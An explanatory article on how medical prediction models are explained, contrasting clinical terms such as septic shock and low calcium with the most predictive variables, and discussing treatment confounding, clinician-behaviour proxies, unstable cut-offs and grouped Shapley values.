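# Clinical terms versus the most predictive variables in explaining medical prediction models

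## Medical prediction models and the terms used to explain them

A medical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's records to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as death in hospital. Researchers fit the model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and hospitals then run it on new patients. Many models are too complicated for people to follow, so developers often attach an explanation to each estimate, usually a short list of the factors that raised or lowered it.

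Suppose a model gives an adult in intensive care a high risk of dying. The explanation might read "creatinine has risen more than 0.35 since its minimum; five calcium tests ordered" or, for the same patient and model, "septic shock; low calcium". Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) discussed a similar creatinine item with staff at a children's hospital. The calcium-test count and the clinical wording are invented for this example. The first wording is closer to what the software computes. The clinical wording is closer to how an intensive-care doctor talks, but it doesn't show which calcium measurement was low, by how much, or whether the model used the calcium value at all.

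### What goes in, what comes out, and who reads it

Each input to a model is a variable, or "feature" in machine-learning papers. A variable can be a raw measurement, but many variables in intensive-care models are calculated from measurements. The patient data in *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026) include raw values, differences between records, minimum, maximum, first and last values, and hours since an event. The framework predicts death during the stay and whether, within the next 24 hours, a patient will need vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), need invasive ventilation, or develop acute kidney injury.

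Barda and colleagues derived 422 variables from the ages, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and other ordinary records of children admitted to intensive care in Pittsburgh in 2015 and 2016. Software then divided each numeric variable into ranges, choosing the cut-offs according to which children had died. A procedure like this can produce a cut-off such as 0.35 without a kidney specialist ever choosing it. The final model used the 146 variables that carried at least some information about death. Variables selected this way are best-accuracy variables, which the training procedure keeps because they help predict the outcome, whether or not they make clinical sense.

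A rule assigns a risk to all patients who meet a set of conditions, such as "age over 80 and normal kidney function." A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. Each path from top to bottom ends in a predicted risk, so each path is a rule. The Pittsburgh model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, in this case 100. A person can read one small tree but can't keep track of 100, so Barda and colleagues explained the forest's predictions with Shapley values, a method that divides a prediction among the variables behind it.

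Such models are usually judged by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Pittsburgh model reached 0.94, which means that in about 94 of every 100 such pairs the child who died had the higher predicted risk. This probably overstates how well the model predicts, because the data for children who survived ran up to discharge, when most were presumably well enough to leave, while the data for children who died stopped 24 hours before death. The AUROC also depends only on the order of patients. Halving every predicted risk would not change it, although a doctor might well act differently on a risk of 20% than on one of 40%.

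Physicians and nurses want different things from explanations of a model's predictions. Barda and colleagues showed prototype displays to 21 staff in three focus groups. The physicians wanted help deciding which patients to put first and judging how sick each one was. The nurses wanted something to act on, such as an alert that a patient's condition had changed or grounds for asking a physician to come. Both groups disliked predictions that ignored what was happening at the bedside. For example, a low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades consciousness, means little in a child whom staff have sedated and paralysed. The participants also wanted to see the baseline risk beside the prediction, because a predicted risk of 40% is more alarming when the baseline is 2%.

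This evidence comes from one hospital, and all the nurses sat in the same session, so group discussion may have increased the contrast between the professions. Little newer evidence has replaced it. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* that little is known about how clinicians perceive and use such displays in intensive care.

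### Septic shock and low calcium

A clinical term is a category that clinicians already use in their reasoning. "Septic shock" and "low calcium" are both clinical terms, though each is more complex than it sounds.

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016), written by a task force of 19 specialists, contains the current definition of septic shock. It defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. No bedside test measures dysregulation, so the task force added criteria that hospitals can apply. A patient meets the criteria for sepsis with an infection and a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 each. Septic shock is the subset of sepsis in which, despite adequate fluids,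 the patient needs vasopressors to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg or higher and has a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L. More than 40% of patients who meet the septic shock criteria die in hospital.

The term "septic shock" combines an infection, a drug, a blood pressure target, a laboratory value and a clinician's judgement that the patient has had enough fluid. Earlier studies defined it with various cut-offs for blood pressure and lactate, and Singer and colleagues attributed the wide spread in reported death rates partly to these differences.

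Whether a patient is labeled as having sepsis depends partly on the SOFA score, which was updated in October 2025 as SOFA-2. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied both versions to 74,615 adults with suspected infection. The versions agreed on who had sepsis in 89.62% of cases. SOFA-2 alone flagged another 6.84%, and the old score alone flagged 3.54%. The share who died in intensive care was 9.23% among patients flagged only by SOFA-2 and 8.31% among those flagged only by the old score, compared with 6.71% among those flagged by neither. Part of the disagreement comes from urine thresholds that SOFA-2 adjusts for body weight. Zhu and colleagues advise hospitals to use both scores until experts settle new sepsis criteria. Switching versions could add or remove the word "sepsis" in an explanation for about one patient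 in ten, even if the patient and the prediction model stayed the same.

Low calcium is harder to define. Laboratories report total calcium, which includes calcium bound to proteins in the blood, and ionized calcium, which is free. Ionized calcium is the biologically active form, as *Early versus deferred intravenous calcium in patients with sepsis and ionized hypocalcemia* explains, and it contributes to heart pumping and blood vessel tone. Fang, Ravindra and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and Analyzing Sepsis States*, give a normal range of 8.8 to 10.7 mg/dL for total calcium and 1.16 to 1.32 mmol/L for ionized calcium. "Low" means below the normal range, though hospitals differ on the exact lower limit. *Management of hypocalcaemia in the critically ill* gives 1.15 mmol/L as the general cut-off for ionized calcium.

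Fang and colleagues used 42 variables to sort the conditions of 16,546 sepsis patients from a Boston hospital into six typical states. Three of the states involved failure of several organs and had the highest death rates. Ionized calcium averaged between 1.07 and 1.09 mmol/L in those three states, and 1.13 or 1.14 in the milder ones. Total calcium did not follow this pattern. Its average was highest, at 8.50 mg/dL, in the state with the highest death rate, and lowest in the other two states with multiple organ failure. A model that used ionized calcium would therefore use different information from one that used total calcium, and an explanation that described both as "low calcium" would hide the difference.

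The gap in ionized calcium between mild and severe states is about 0.05 mmol/L, less than half the usual spread between patients within a state, so it is a weak guide to any one patient's severity. Other studies of the link between low calcium and severity do not all agree. Iqbal, Rehmani and colleagues (2008), in *Hypocalcemia in a Saudi intensive care unit*, found low ionized calcium in 22.2% of their least sick patients, 40.4% of the middle group and 53.9% of the sickest. *Investigation and management of hypocalcaemia amongst critically ill patients* reports no correlation, but it covered only 53 patients, three-quarters of whom had low ionized calcium on admission, which left few patients with normal levels for comparison.

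Another weakness of the term is that it applies to most critically ill patients, so it can do little to explain why one is at higher risk than another. *Management of hypocalcaemia in the critically ill* estimates that 55% to 88.5% of these patients have low ionized calcium. In the Boston data, the average patient in each of the six states was low on both measurements. The added danger seems to occur at extreme values, as *Early versus deferred intravenous calcium in patients with sepsis and ionized hypocalcemia* notes from large cohorts, but a single category groups those values with barely abnormal ones.

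### Variables for the model and variables for the reader

Raw variables are not necessarily a better explanation than clinical terms. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) distinguish model-ready variables from interpretable ones. Model-ready variables are in the form the software expects, which may mean rescaled, converted to codes or with gaps filled in. These steps tend to improve prediction and make the variables harder to read. Interpretable variables follow the way people think about the world. To get them, a developer may have to undo the earlier steps or add new ones, such as replacing equal-width age bands with "infant" and "toddler".

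"Interpretable" covers several properties, and a variable can have some and lack others. The ones that bear on clinical explanations are these:

| Property | A variable has it when | In the intensive-care example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | it correlates with the outcome | any variable worth keeping in the model |
| Meaningful | users have reason to believe that it relates to the outcome | rising creatinine; perhaps not a count of tests |
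| Understandable | it refers to a real quantity that users can reason about | a calcium level |
| Human-worded | the wording is what users would naturally choose | "creatinine is rising", not "Cr change from min > 0.35" |
| Abstract concept | experts have combined several variables into one idea | septic shock |
| Trackable | users can trace it back to the raw data | a creatinine change shown beside the laboratory results |
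| Simulatable | users could recompute it themselves | "low calcium", but only once someone states the test and the cut-off |

The scheme is based on the team's own projects in five fields, not on an experiment. But it does fill a gap, since Zytek and colleagues found that only 30 of 106 papers mentioning interpretable features, or some equivalent, offered a definition or measure of the idea.

Clinicians do not always prefer a broader term to values they can trace back to the patient. *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022) describes a project in which six clinicians, with an average of 17.5 years of experience, worked with models that predicted complications after heart surgery. They had trouble with summary variables such as a heart-rate trend because they could not tell how the software had computed them. They preferred to see how the summaries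 related to the original values, where they could spot anomalies themselves. Education researchers in another project by the same team, by contrast, liked having many variables combined into "participation".

### Fidelity, plausibility and the two kinds of grouping

An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computes, and its plausibility is how well it fits what clinicians believe about the body and care. Readers can easily mistake plausibility for fidelity, because an explanation that sounds right seems to describe the model correctly.

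In a project on child-welfare screening, Zytek and colleagues encountered an explanation that was faithful to the model but implausible to the person who had to use it. The model was linear and added up a weighted contribution from each of more than 400 variables, so the display could report each contribution directly. For one case, it listed two parents' missing dates of birth as a factor that significantly lowered the risk to the child. A domain expert objected that they "can't imagine [this] is protective".

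The reverse can happen in the invented intensive-care example. Suppose the model receives the number of calcium tests but never their results. The number of tests may predict death because it reflects how worried the doctors are. If the patient's calcium happens to be low, "low calcium" is true of the patient and medically sensible, but it is the wrong explanation of the model's prediction, because the model would have given the same risk if all five tests had come back normal. Correcting the patient's calcium would therefore not in itself lower the predicted risk.

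When an explanation looks clinically implausible, it is often hard to tell whether the problem is in the model or the explanation. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) describes a way of training deep neural networks so that a small decision tree can imitate them. The tree for in-hospital death predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some young patients with it, which many clinicians would question. The network may really behave this way, perhaps because the records contain such patients, or the tree may imitate the network poorly for these patients. Finding out requires comparing the tree with the network, and both with the patient data, rather than just reading the tree more closely.

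Explanations can use clinical terms to group either variables or patients. Grouping variables means, for example, showing everything the model computes from blood pressure as one item. All the staff in the Pittsburgh focus groups preferred this to a list of separate variables. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) groups patients. At physicians' suggestion, it divides intensive-care patients into three regions by SOFA score and gives each region its own small trees. An intensivist who looked through nine of the trees found the regions helpful because they let him connect the model to categories of patient he already had in mind, such as patients unlikely to need any intervention. This was only one reader's opinion, and it doesn't show that the trees lead to better decisions.

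A clinical term is a grouping variable when it is used to bundle a model's variables or to sort patients, and "septic shock" could do both. It could gather the lactate, blood-pressure and vasopressor variables under one heading in the explanation of a patient's prediction. It could also divide the ward into patients in shock and patients not in shock, with separate rules for each group.

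## Why the most predictive variables can make little clinical sense

A heading such as "septic shock" fairly summarizes a model's variables only if they describe the patient's illness. The most predictive variables are those that best separated patients who died from those who survived in past records. Those records reflect the patients' disease, but also their treatment, the tests doctors chose to order and the habits of the people who entered the data, so the variables often describe more than the illness.

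### Treatment can hide a danger

The best-known case comes from a 1990s project to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 variables, including age, existing diseases, blood tests and chest X-rays. The researchers fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

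One of the eight was a rule learner. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes it in detail. It generates a large set of if-then rules, then selects the subset with the lowest total penalty for mistakes. A death among patients labeled "low risk" could be penalized up to 80 times as heavily as a needless "high risk" label. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, the program produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

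Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the rule looked like a mistake. But in a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalled that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They explained that hospitals admitted asthmatic patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and that this care worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die at home but only 8% die in intensive care, compared with 11% of all admitted patients. The records would include only the death rates under hospital care. A model fitted to them would correctly predict that asthmatics die less often under the usual care, but it would dangerously underestimate their risk if a doctor sent them home.

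Statisticians call this confounding by treatment. It violates an assumption that Ambrosino and colleagues had already pointed out. Their data covered only inpatients, so using the model to choose patients for home treatment meant assuming that patients who rarely died in hospital would not die more often at home.

The neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables. On the 14,199 patients, they led by only about 0.02. The team still decided not to use them on patients. The rule learner had found the asthma pattern, so the networks surely had too, but nobody could see it in them. The team could have removed the asthma variable or retrained the networks without asthmatic patients, but it worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Logistic regression also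 contained the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which a person could see and change to zero or a positive number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a more flexible model that people can still read. It gives each variable its own risk curve and each of ten pairs of variables a heat map, then sums the results. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma again appeared to lower risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. An expert can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

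Redrawing the curve will probably make the model score worse on the test patients, because they received the same care as the training patients. In his slides for *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana notes that a model scores better on the test set when it predicts such patterns. The expert also can't determine from the data how far to raise the curve, because the data include no asthmatics whom doctors sent home.

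The doctors' explanation of the asthma rule was an informed guess, but later work with intensive-care treatment records supports the general mechanism. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) first reports the effects in the pneumonia data. After adjustment for the other variables, asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, chronic lung disease with 18% lower odds, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds. The researchers then studied three decades of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. In the most recent set, risk was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell at higher levels, although higher creatinine means worse kidney function. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Similarly, patients with sodium above 155 mEq/L, a dangerous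 level, died less often than patients at 145, and staff gave more water and electrolytes to patients with very high sodium.

These are still associations. Some patients with very high creatinine may be on long-term dialysis, where such values are usual, and their presence would also make the top of the range look safer. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing cause will take prospective studies.

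### Records carry clinicians' suspicion

Doctors choose which patients to test and how often. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Those in a category for severe illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients. The number of tests is therefore predictive because it is a proxy for how ill a patient is, or how ill a doctor thinks the patient is.

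The order for a laboratory test can be more informative than its result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 kinds of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, having an order on record was associated with the odds of survival. The timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did in 118 of the 174 tests for which they compared the two. Patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at an unusual hour did worse, on average, than patients with an abnormal count. Clinicians usually order a blood test in the middle of the night because they are worried about the patient.

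Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, asked how well a model could predict from such behavior alone. They distinguish clinician-initiated data, such as prescriptions, referrals and non-routine test orders, from data that come from the patient's body, such as test results. They used hospital billing data. For a patient with a heart attack, the first day's charges might include an ECG, two blood cultures, aspirin and heparin, but not the test results. The model also received basic facts such as age, type of insurance and type of admission, but no laboratory values, vital signs or notes.

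The study covered 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. Using charges from the first calendar day, the model reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records. It also scored lower than the published model for stays of a week or more (0.82 versus 0.86) and for readmission within 30 days (0.71 versus 0.77).

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call the gap modest, but that understates it for deaths. The billing model ranks 11 of every 100 pairs of patients wrongly, and the full-record model only 5. But the billing model used data from a shorter period. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., it had half an hour of data, while the full-record model had 24 hours. The two models also came from different hospitals, so the comparison is rough. The billing model's score of 0.89 doesn't measure clinicians' suspicion alone, because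 charges include routine care and treatments, and basic facts about patients accounted for much of the performance.

Suppose a hospital buys a model with an AUROC of 0.90 whose explanations mention only kidney function, blood pressure and low calcium. The score isn't evidence that the predictions come from the patient's physiology, since a model with no physiological measurements can score nearly as well. Nor does it prove that they don't, because two models can reach similar scores in different ways. To find out, developers would have to compare the model with one that uses only clinicians' actions, or check its predictions for patients whose clinicians ordered tests out of concern but got normal results.

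The difference matters most for those patients. After a normal result, the doctor may rule out the suspected condition, but a model that relies on the test having been ordered, like the invented one that counted calcium tests, still gives a high risk. If its explanation mentions the suspected disease, the doctor may order more tests to find out what the model detected, even though its prediction reflects only the doctor's earlier suspicion.

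The same action can also mean different things in different patients. A model trained on all admissions predicted outcomes after heart attacks less well than one trained only on heart-attack patients. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest this is because an order's meaning is clearer when the diagnosis is known.

Deleting test orders from a model's inputs doesn't remove all information about which tests doctors ordered. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that receives laboratory values after other software has filled in the missing ones, and the filled-in data still contain some of this information.

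Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this problem from data leakage, in which a model's inputs include information from after the prediction, such as a discharge code. An order for a lactate test is legitimately in the record when the model runs. But a hospital that wants a warning before its staff suspect anything can't rely on the test having been ordered yet.

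Their paper is a viewpoint that brings together existing evidence on two versions of a sepsis model from Epic, a company that sells hospital record systems. The early version had an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When evaluators also excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The updated version's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.92 across the full period before sepsis to 0.80 to 0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

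The two evaluations used different cut-off events, so they don't show exactly how much the product improved. Excluding later predictions also changes which patients remain and how common sepsis is among them, so Yang and colleagues warn against treating the size of a drop in performance as the contribution of clinical judgment. The updated model's results suggest that a sepsis model can perform well without visible signs that doctors suspect sepsis, although doctors may have been worried before they ordered anything.

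### Variables and cut-offs with no bedside name

Some variables describe the body in terms that doctors don't use. One example is "Creatinine has risen more than 0.35 since its minimum." Doctors talk about rising creatinine, but they would usually measure the rise from the patient's normal level or from yesterday's value, and the lowest value on record may be neither.

The variable can also depend on how often staff tested the patient. Suppose four tests give creatinine values of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 mg/dL. The rise since the minimum is 0.4, which is over the cut-off. If the doctor had ordered only the first and last tests, the rise would be 0.3, which is under it, even though the patient's kidneys would be the same. More tests give more chances of catching a low value, so a variable that looks purely physiological also partly reflects how concerned the doctor was. The same is true of maximums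 and ranges.

Software can also choose cut-offs that make little clinical sense. The pneumonia rule learner produced a rule that predicts low risk for patients younger than 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 mm Hg. The project's clinical experts had put every oxygen pressure up to 59 in their lowest category, so the rule's cut-off falls among values that a doctor would find alarming. The database also recorded both normal and missing values as zero. If the program treated those zeros as numbers, a young patient with normal oxygen would not have met the rule.

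Software chooses such cut-offs because conventional ranges discard information. When Caruana and colleagues replaced the continuous measurements in their pneumonia model with the ranges from the original project, the AUROC fell by about 0.01. They describe these ranges as clinically meaningful and defined by medical experts, and give as an example the age bands 64 to 68, 69 to 72, 73 to 75 and so on. But Cooper and colleagues report that they chose nearly identical bands in one of their models so that each would hold roughly the same number of patients. At least some of the "clinical" ranges may therefore have been chosen for statistical reasons.

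A cut-off can be precise but unstable. *Advancing preoperative planning technology in total joint arthroplasty* describes a calculator for the risk of death within a year of joint replacement. Under one statistical criterion, the threshold for elevated risk was 0.500%, which the model's average prediction crossed at age 71.1. Under another, it was 0.767%, which the average prediction crossed at age 79.0. The higher threshold also varied between subsets of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.275 percentage points. If an explanation gave "older than 71.1" as a reason for high risk, that number would largely reflect the developer's choice of criterion.

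Jumps in risk at round numbers are also suspect. In the pneumonia data, Lengerich and colleagues found that risk jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mm Hg. Biological risk probably changes smoothly there, and they attribute the jump to doctors treating patients differently on either side of 80. Such a cut-off can look familiar to clinicians because it reflects how they treat patients.

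### Correlated variables can replace one another

Many measurements carry overlapping information. Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen (BUN), another waste product, both rise when the kidneys fail. Once a model contains one of them, the other adds little, and chance variation in the data can determine which one the training procedure keeps.

In a linear model with two variables whose correlation is ρ, the sampling variance of each weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. This factor is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99. If the correlation is positive and both variables are on the same scale, the sum of the two weights can still be estimated precisely. Refitting the model on a new sample of patients could therefore move most of the weight from creatinine to BUN while leaving the predictions almost unchanged. A procedure that drops weak variables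 could keep only creatinine in one sample and only BUN in another, which would change the explanation.

The lists differed widely in the pneumonia project. Seven of its models each had a fixed set of 6 to 46 variables, and only five variables appeared in all seven: cancer, breathing rate, altered mental status, BUN and blood pH. Cooper and colleagues compared the models by their error rates, meaning the share of patients who died among those predicted to survive. These rates were within one percentage point of each other when the models predicted survival for between 10% and 60% of patients.

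That is weaker evidence that the variables are interchangeable than it sounds. The error rates were under 1.5% when the models predicted survival for about 30% of patients, so one percentage point could be a large relative difference. The project estimated that showing a difference between logistic regression and another model would take about 450,000 patients on average. Age also turned out to be hard to replace. The six-variable model, which lacked it, could not identify a very safe group smaller than 36% of patients. The study shows that the choice of variables depends on the method, but it compared methods on only one sample. The conclusion that the choice can also change with a new sample comes from the arithmetic.

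A model can also split one effect across several overlapping variables. Caruana and colleagues' second model predicts readmission within 30 days from almost 4,000 variables. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the four variables that contributed most were the numbers of hospital stays ever and in the past 12, 6 and 3 months. A stay last month counts in all four. Each contribution looks moderate, but together they multiply the patient's odds of readmission by about three. If developers removed three of the counts and retrained the model, it would probably assign much of their effect to the fourth, and the explanation would show one strong reason instead of four weaker ones.

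### Which surprises to trust

A variable or rule that puzzles clinicians may reflect a real fact about patients, a pattern that lasts only while care stays the same, or a fault in the data.

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) reports what may be a real surprise, that clinicians overestimated the danger of old age. In its intensive-care data, being over 80 did not by itself raise the risk of death if the patient's physiology was otherwise sound. But Lengerich and colleagues found that risk rose at 80 in all three of their intensive-care datasets after adjusting for other variables. Doctors may also admit only the fitter patients over 80 to intensive care, in which case the 2019 finding depends on admission practice.

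The asthma rule is one of the patterns that depend on care. It is true of the patients in the records, and it should hold for new patients as long as hospitals treat asthmatics in the same way. The predictive value of a night-time blood test likewise depends on when doctors order such tests, which varies between hospitals. Over the three decades of Boston data, the risk associated with high BUN shrank, the apparent safety of very high creatinine increased, and the odd pattern in sodium persisted. A pattern can last for decades and still be a product of treatment, so testing a model on new patients from the same hospital can't show that a surprising pattern is biological. Treatment records, as with dialysis, and data from a hospital with different practices can help show whether treatment explains a pattern.

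Artefacts are often easier to expose because someone can check the underlying records. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero because the database had stored every normal rate as zero. Caruana and colleagues found this after a strange risk curve led them to check the data, which contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. In other datasets, miscoded coma scores and missing oxygen values have produced surprising rules. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) found in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* that even errors in a minority of pneumonia cases substantially shifted the death rate. Small samples can also create artefacts. The pneumonia model showed risk falling after age 100, but the data included very few patients that old, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that the drop wasn't real.

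Artefacts always need correcting, but a pattern that depends on care needs correcting only for some uses of the model. Caruana's slides describe the pneumonia model as good for health insurers, who need to forecast deaths under the care patients actually get, but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

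## Combining a model's variables into clinical terms after training

A hospital can give clinicians more familiar explanations without changing its prediction model. The model still uses the most predictive variables and makes the same predictions, so its AUROC stays the same. Software calculates how much each variable contributed to a patient's predicted risk, and developers group these contributions under headings such as "shock" or "low calcium". The explanations may be less faithful to the model, because a heading can hide or misdescribe what the model computed.

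### Dividing a prediction among variables

The contributions are usually Shapley values, commonly computed with SHAP software. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of models for sepsis patients in intensive care, found that SHAP was the most common explanation method. But most of the studies it covered used their explanation methods to rank variables across all patients, not to explain one patient's risk to a clinician.

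The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. When it explains a prediction, the players are the variables, and the payout is the difference between this patient's prediction and the model's average prediction. The prediction changes as the patient's values are revealed one variable at a time, and the size of each change can depend on the order. A high lactate may raise the prediction a lot if it comes first, but less if a high vasopressor dose has already raised it. The Shapley value of lactate is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

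For M variables, the Shapley value of variable j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of variables that leaves out j, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before j. v(S) is the prediction based only on those variables, so the second bracket is the change in the prediction when j is added right after them. With only two variables, lactate's value would be the average of the changes it causes when it comes first and when it comes second.

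*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) lists the properties that make this division attractive. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Two variables get equal values if adding either one to any set of the other variables makes the same difference, and a variable gets zero if adding it never makes a difference.

Most models can't run with inputs missing, so software has to estimate v(S). One way is to average the predictions for patients with similar values for the variables in S. An easier way is to fill in the missing variables with values from other patients, but this ignores correlations between variables. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, warn that the easier way can give inconsistent explanations when variables are correlated, as they usually are in medicine. Two Shapley explanations of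 the same prediction can therefore differ because of how v(S) was estimated, even before the variables are grouped.

### A worked case

Suppose a model estimates the risk of death from eight variables, and developers add up the variables' Shapley values under three headings. All the numbers are invented.

| Heading | Contributions of the variables | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | lowest blood pressure +0.40; lactate +0.50; vasopressor dose +0.30; blood pressure trend −0.10 | +1.10 |
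| Low calcium | lowest calcium +0.25; number of calcium tests +0.15 | +0.40 |
| Creatinine | level +0.60; change −0.55 | +0.05 |

The contributions are in log-odds, which for a risk p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A baseline risk of 10% has log-odds of ln(0.10/0.90), or about −2.20. The three headings add 1.55, giving −0.65, which corresponds to a risk of about 34%.

Log-odds are convenient because they add up, but the same contribution can change the risk by different amounts. The +1.10 for shock triples the odds, which would raise a risk of 10% to 25%, or a risk of 50% to 75%. Even for this patient, shock adds 15 percentage points if it is counted first and about 20 if it is counted after the other two headings. A display that shows percentage points for each heading has to choose an order or average over orders.

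The first fault of this method is that large contributions can cancel within a total. In the table, the creatinine level makes the largest single contribution (+0.60), but the change in creatinine (−0.55) almost cancels it, as might happen for a patient whose creatinine is high but falling. A doctor who sees only "creatinine +0.05" would conclude that the kidneys hardly matter to the prediction. If the fall stopped the next day and the −0.55 went to zero, with everything else the same, the predicted risk would rise from 34% to 48%, and the doctor would see this large jump come from the factor at the bottom of the list. Showing the positive and negative parts side by side would avoid this but make the display busier.

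Effects can also cancel within a single variable's Shapley value. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, give an example in which the output depends on three variables, yet all three Shapley values are zero. Each variable raises the output in some combinations and lowers it by the same amount in others. A total near zero is therefore poor evidence that a clinical term played no part in the prediction.

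The calcium total has a different fault, because more than a third of it comes from the number of tests, a proxy for how worried the doctors were. A doctor who reads "low calcium +0.40" might expect correcting the calcium to remove the whole amount, but the test count would still contribute +0.15. In another patient, a normal calcium might contribute −0.05 and the tests +0.15, so the explanation would show "low calcium +0.10" for a patient whose calcium is normal.

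Developers could move the test count to a separate heading such as "frequent testing". They could also call the group "calcium measurements", which describes the source of the variables rather than the patient. The shock heading needs similar care because low blood pressure, high lactate and vasopressors can also occur in a patient who is bleeding heavily. The model would add the same +1.10 for that patient, but "septic shock" would be the wrong heading because the definition requires an infection and no variable in the group measures infection.

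### Adding up variables or treating each group as one player

The totals in the table are sums of individual Shapley values. Another method applies the Shapley formula to whole groups instead of individual variables, so all the shock variables are included or left out together.

Adding up the credit for each group's variables can give a different result from treating each group as a single player. Suppose the prediction rises only when high lactate, a vasopressor and high creatinine are all present. Lactate and the vasopressor belong to the shock group, and creatinine belongs to the kidney group. Whatever order the variables are added in, the last one gets all the credit. Each variable comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3, which gives shock 2/3 and kidneys 1/3. If the groups are the players, each group comes last in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2.

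Both answers divide the same prediction correctly, but in this kind of case, adding up favors the group with more variables. A training procedure may keep four variables derived from blood pressure and one from creatinine only because they improved accuracy a little, and the sums can then make blood pressure look more important than creatinine. Treating groups as players avoids this. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) calls the sums "trivial" group explanations because the calculation doesn't use the groups.

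Jullum and colleagues proved that the two methods agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Groups of medical variables are rarely independent. Shock damages the kidneys, for example, so lactate and creatinine often rise together. In simulations with ten variables, the methods' results differed more as the correlation between variables in different groups increased.

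The simulations also showed a large gap between the two methods in a nonlinear model with independent variables. This was probably sampling error, because every interaction in the model involved only two variables. When variables are independent, both methods split such an interaction equally if the two variables are in different groups, and give it all to one group if they are in the same one. The methods can give different results even without correlation when an effect needs three or more variables, as in the shock and kidney example.

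Using groups as players also takes much less computation. The formula for one variable has 2^(M−1) terms, or about 4 × 10^43 for the Pittsburgh model's 146 variables, so software has to use shortcuts or approximations. With a dozen groups, the formula for each group would have 2,048 terms.

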